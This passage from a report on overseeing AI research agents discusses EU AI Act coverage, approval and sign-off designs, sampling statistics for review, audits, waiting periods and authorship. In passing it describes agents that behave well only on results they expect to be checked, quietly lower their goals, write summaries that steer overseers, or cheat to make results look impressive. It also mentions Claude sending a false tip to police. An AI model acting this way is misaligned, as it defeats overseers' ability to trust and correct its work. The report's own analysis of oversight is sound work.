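About four real flaws therefore got through. The true number is higher if the planted flaws were easier to spot than the real ones, and planting flaws can't test for kinds that nobody has thought of.

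*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that AI companies also look back at how well their oversight worked, though it ranks this among its most laborious proposals. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Better agents may narrow the gap by making fewer errors and freeing researchers to review more. They may also widen it by producing more work, raising the stakes of each decision and leaving researchers with less first-hand knowledge of the code. Even a company with enough qualified reviewers may decide that using them costs too much.

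### Which research agents the EU's rules cover

The AI Act does not apply to systems or models that a company developed and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this exemption is narrow because science must be the only purpose of both developing and using the system. On this reading, a general coding agent such as Claude Code doesn't become exempt when a biologist uses it.

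A system such as the AI Scientist is a harder case, because its developers built it for research but used a general-purpose language model. The exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo considers it an open question whether a system built for research qualifies if the model inside it does not.

The Act also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, without defining either. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law that is based on the purpose and scale of the research. By that test, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as science, whereas making more efficient use of graphics chips would count as product research. Scale can mislead, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. Purpose can too, since a discovery made out of curiosity may later be used in a product.

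Most research agents therefore probably don't qualify for the exemption, but Article 14 is unlikely to cover them anyway because it applies only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of products, as well as systems used in eight areas. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure and the six named in White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*: education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that trains image classifiers or looks for proofs doesn't belong to any of these areas.

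Marketing could bring a research agent under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't rule out high-risk uses. A company that sells a general-purpose agent might have to exclude those uses explicitly or design the agent to meet Article 14, even for customers who only do research.

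The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Mayer Brown adds that the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, though this is somewhat uncertain for systems run by public authorities.

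Other parts of the Act already apply to the companies that make the underlying models. Those with the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The code of practice for these companies lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. These rules give the Commission some power over the most consequential research agents, but they don't guarantee that anyone reviewing the agents' work has enough time or knowledge.

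It is less clear whether the Act applies when a company uses a model only internally, as AI developers do with some of their strongest research agents. The European Commission says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when that use is essential to providing a product or service to others in the EU, or affects people's rights there. Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use but calls the question open. The Commission also reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the research exemptions.

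### Approving, stepping in and signing off

The law leaves most laboratories free to choose their own form of oversight, so the conditions are more useful as a test of the options. Requiring approval for every action does well on authority, because nothing happens without the overseer's consent. It does badly on time, because approval fatigue sets in, and on information, because the overseer sees the work in pieces too small to judge. In the optimizer project from the start of this report, the agent's change to the number of samples would have looked harmless on its own. A reviewer could object only if they knew that the rival methods had been tested with a different number.

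Anthropic argues against requiring this kind of approval, saying that a rule that people must approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Article 14 takes a similar approach, since it requires oversight to suit the system's risk, autonomy and context instead of prescribing one procedure.

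Requiring that somebody be "in a position" to intervene is sensible for a coding agent whose mistakes show up in tests. Anthropic notes that this approach may work less well where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Much open-ended research is like that. An overseer with a stop button and a live log may not realize that the agent has abandoned the right hypothesis. A regulator would also find it hard to verify that the standard is being met. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in flexible rules. Planting flaws in the agent's work to see whether overseers catch them would make the standard easier to test.

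A third option is to require a person to approve a few chosen decisions. Article 14 does this for AI that identifies people at a distance from biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

An obvious first step is to require human approval before a research agent does anything that nobody can undo. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would need about 80 approvals, few enough for someone to read each request properly. The sample covers all kinds of work, and Claude classified the actions, so the share in research could be quite different.

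Reversible decisions can matter too. The agents in the shadow evaluations ruined their papers by settling on a weak approach early on, a decision they could have reversed at any time during the following days. A laboratory would therefore also want a person to sign off when an agent sets or changes its measure of success, drops its main hypothesis, or draws a general claim from a few failures. The experiments with AutoResearchClaw give this some support, since papers from runs with three checkpoints scored about as well as papers from runs with approvals at all 23 stages.

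If the agent writes the summary for sign-off, it also decides which alternatives to mention, and an overseer who reads only that summary is likely to agree with it. The request for sign-off should therefore include the raw results and the options the agent rejected. The agent also has to recognise when a decision needs sign-off. A program can detect some of these decisions, such as an edit to the evaluation code, but it is harder to detect automatically that an agent has switched to a less ambitious goal without saying so.

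### Checking a sample

Reviewers who can't read everything can check a random sample thoroughly. This gives them the time and information to judge the results they check, but the sample may include none of the flawed ones.

Suppose agents produce 20 results and two are flawed. If a reviewer picks four at random, the chance that the first is sound is 18/20, the chance that the second is also sound is 17/19, and so on. For two flaws among N results, the chance that a sample of n misses both simplifies to

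(N − n)(N − n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With N = 20 and n = 4, this is (16 × 15) / (20 × 19), or 63%, so the reviewer has a 37% chance of finding at least one flaw.

| Results checked out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one flaw | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 3% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 16 | 97% | 63% |

When a batch of work contains two flaws, checking half of it usually finds at least one, but finds both less than a quarter of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to deciding whether to trust a batch than to correcting it. A laboratory that finds a flaw should look for the same problem in the results it didn't check.

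These figures assume the reviewer recognises every flaw they come across. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 37% to 19% with four checks and from 76% to 44% with ten. Doubling the share of flaws a reviewer recognises can raise this chance more than doubling the number of checks.

Random sampling works well even as output grows, as long as flaws stay common. If 200 of 2,000 results are flawed, ten random checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. But if only two are flawed, the chance is 1%. So if a laboratory's agents rarely make serious mistakes, a small random sample will nearly always contain none, even in months when the agents have made one.

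Flaws often cluster, which can raise or lower the chance of finding them, depending on which results a reviewer checks. Suppose the 20 results come from ten sessions with two results each, and one session used a broken dataset, so both of its results are wrong. A reviewer who checks four results has a 20% chance of finding the problem if they come from two sessions, and a 40% chance if they come from four.

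Knowing where flaws tend to occur helps even more. Mistakes and cheating often produce results that look surprisingly good. If both flaws are among the eight most impressive results, a reviewer who checks four of those eight will find at least one flaw 79% of the time. If the flaws are elsewhere, the reviewer will find none. It would be sensible to use most of the checks on suspicious results and choose the rest at random.

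An agent that can predict which results people will check could behave well only on those. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing the sample after the work is finished. But no choice of sample helps if all the results rest on the same false assumption and the reviewer shares it, a situation Bowkis and colleagues worry about in alignment research. Someone would have to question the assumption directly, for example by having a second team answer the same question in another way.

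### Assessment from outside

A company's own reviewers may find it hard to stop a project that their employer wants to finish. Outsiders are freer to object, but they depend on the company for information. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

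As a remedy, Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the company. His five principles for legislation include testing and auditing, as well as embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a partial trial of this. The METR team understood the subject and had more information and time than any outside reader of a risk report has. But METR could not stop anything at Anthropic, and the company decided how much of the evidence the public would see.

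An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Compulsory audits are an improvement on outside reviews that a company can call off, but the law covers only the largest developers and not the many laboratories that use their agents.

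A year is also a long time in this field. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months or so, it will grow about tenfold between one annual audit and the next:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Within a year of an audit, the company will probably have replaced the models that were audited. Findings about how the company reviews its agents' work should stay relevant longer than findings about what a particular model can do. Annual audits therefore make more sense as a check on a company's own people and procedures than as a substitute for them.

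### Thresholds and waiting periods

AI companies also set themselves thresholds of capability or speed that are supposed to prompt more caution. Anthropic's safety policy has one for progress accelerated by AI. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current ones.

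Acting on expected acceleration helps because a company that waits for proof may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, especially if the company redacts the evidence behind it. Whether a threshold improves oversight also depends on what the company does after crossing it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment and a first small step. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

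A waiting period provides time, which the other proposals most often lack, but it doesn't provide people to use that time. Two weeks is also short compared with how long careful checks have taken. METR needed 11 weeks for its assessment, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a single attack on a weakened cipher, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice that Claude had sent a false tip to the police. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. METR's assessment would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

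Critics consider the commitments far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the new promise barely slows AI development, which Häggström had earlier compared to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström optimistically assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Fourteen days for each generation would total 84 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

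In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

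These criticisms mostly concern how much the measures delay dangerous AI. A short wait could still be worthwhile as oversight if reviewers use it to run tests that would otherwise happen after the model had started work, and if a bad result would extend the wait. The rule also needs a clear boundary, because it allows safety research during the 14 days, and a better way of training models to be honest may also make them more capable. Scientific research under the EU's exemption can turn into product research in a similar way. An outsider would need access to records of what the model had been doing to confirm that Anthropic kept to the rule.

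### Who answers for the work

Most scientists who use research agents don't work at a company with safety thresholds or in-house evaluators. For them, the main safeguard is that somebody puts their name to the result. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (*Frontiers in Genetics*), Pennock (2026) argues that an agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for what it contributed, and also objects to calling such systems scientists.

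On this view, people who use agents must, as authors, oversee and manage them carefully, disclose accurately what they did, and respond to questions and concerns about the work from other scientists and the public. These duties don't shrink as agents improve. A scientist who contributed one sentence of guidance to a paper is as answerable for it as one who ran every experiment, which matches what participants in Ai2's interviews wanted. The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, updated in May 2026, similarly stress accountability, transparency and responsibility, according to civil.today's *Updated guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026). The guidelines are not binding.

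Holding scientists responsible for their agents' work gives them a reason to check it, but not the means. Green's warning about governments also applies to universities. If a university lets its researchers publish whatever their agents produce and then blames them for the errors, it has someone to hold responsible, but the work is no more reliable. A named author needs the same information, understanding, time and authority as any other overseer.

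If scientists must be able to answer for every result they publish, the time they have for checking limits how many they can publish. Claude's attack on the weakened cipher, for example, took two people several hundred hours to check and write up. At ten hours a week, 300 hours of such work would take one scientist 30 weeks. Most results need far less checking, and proof checkers or a second team's agents can do part of it. But if an agent can produce a paper every night and a scientist needs a week to be sure of one, the scientist has to leave most of the papers unpublished or sign some they can't vouch for.
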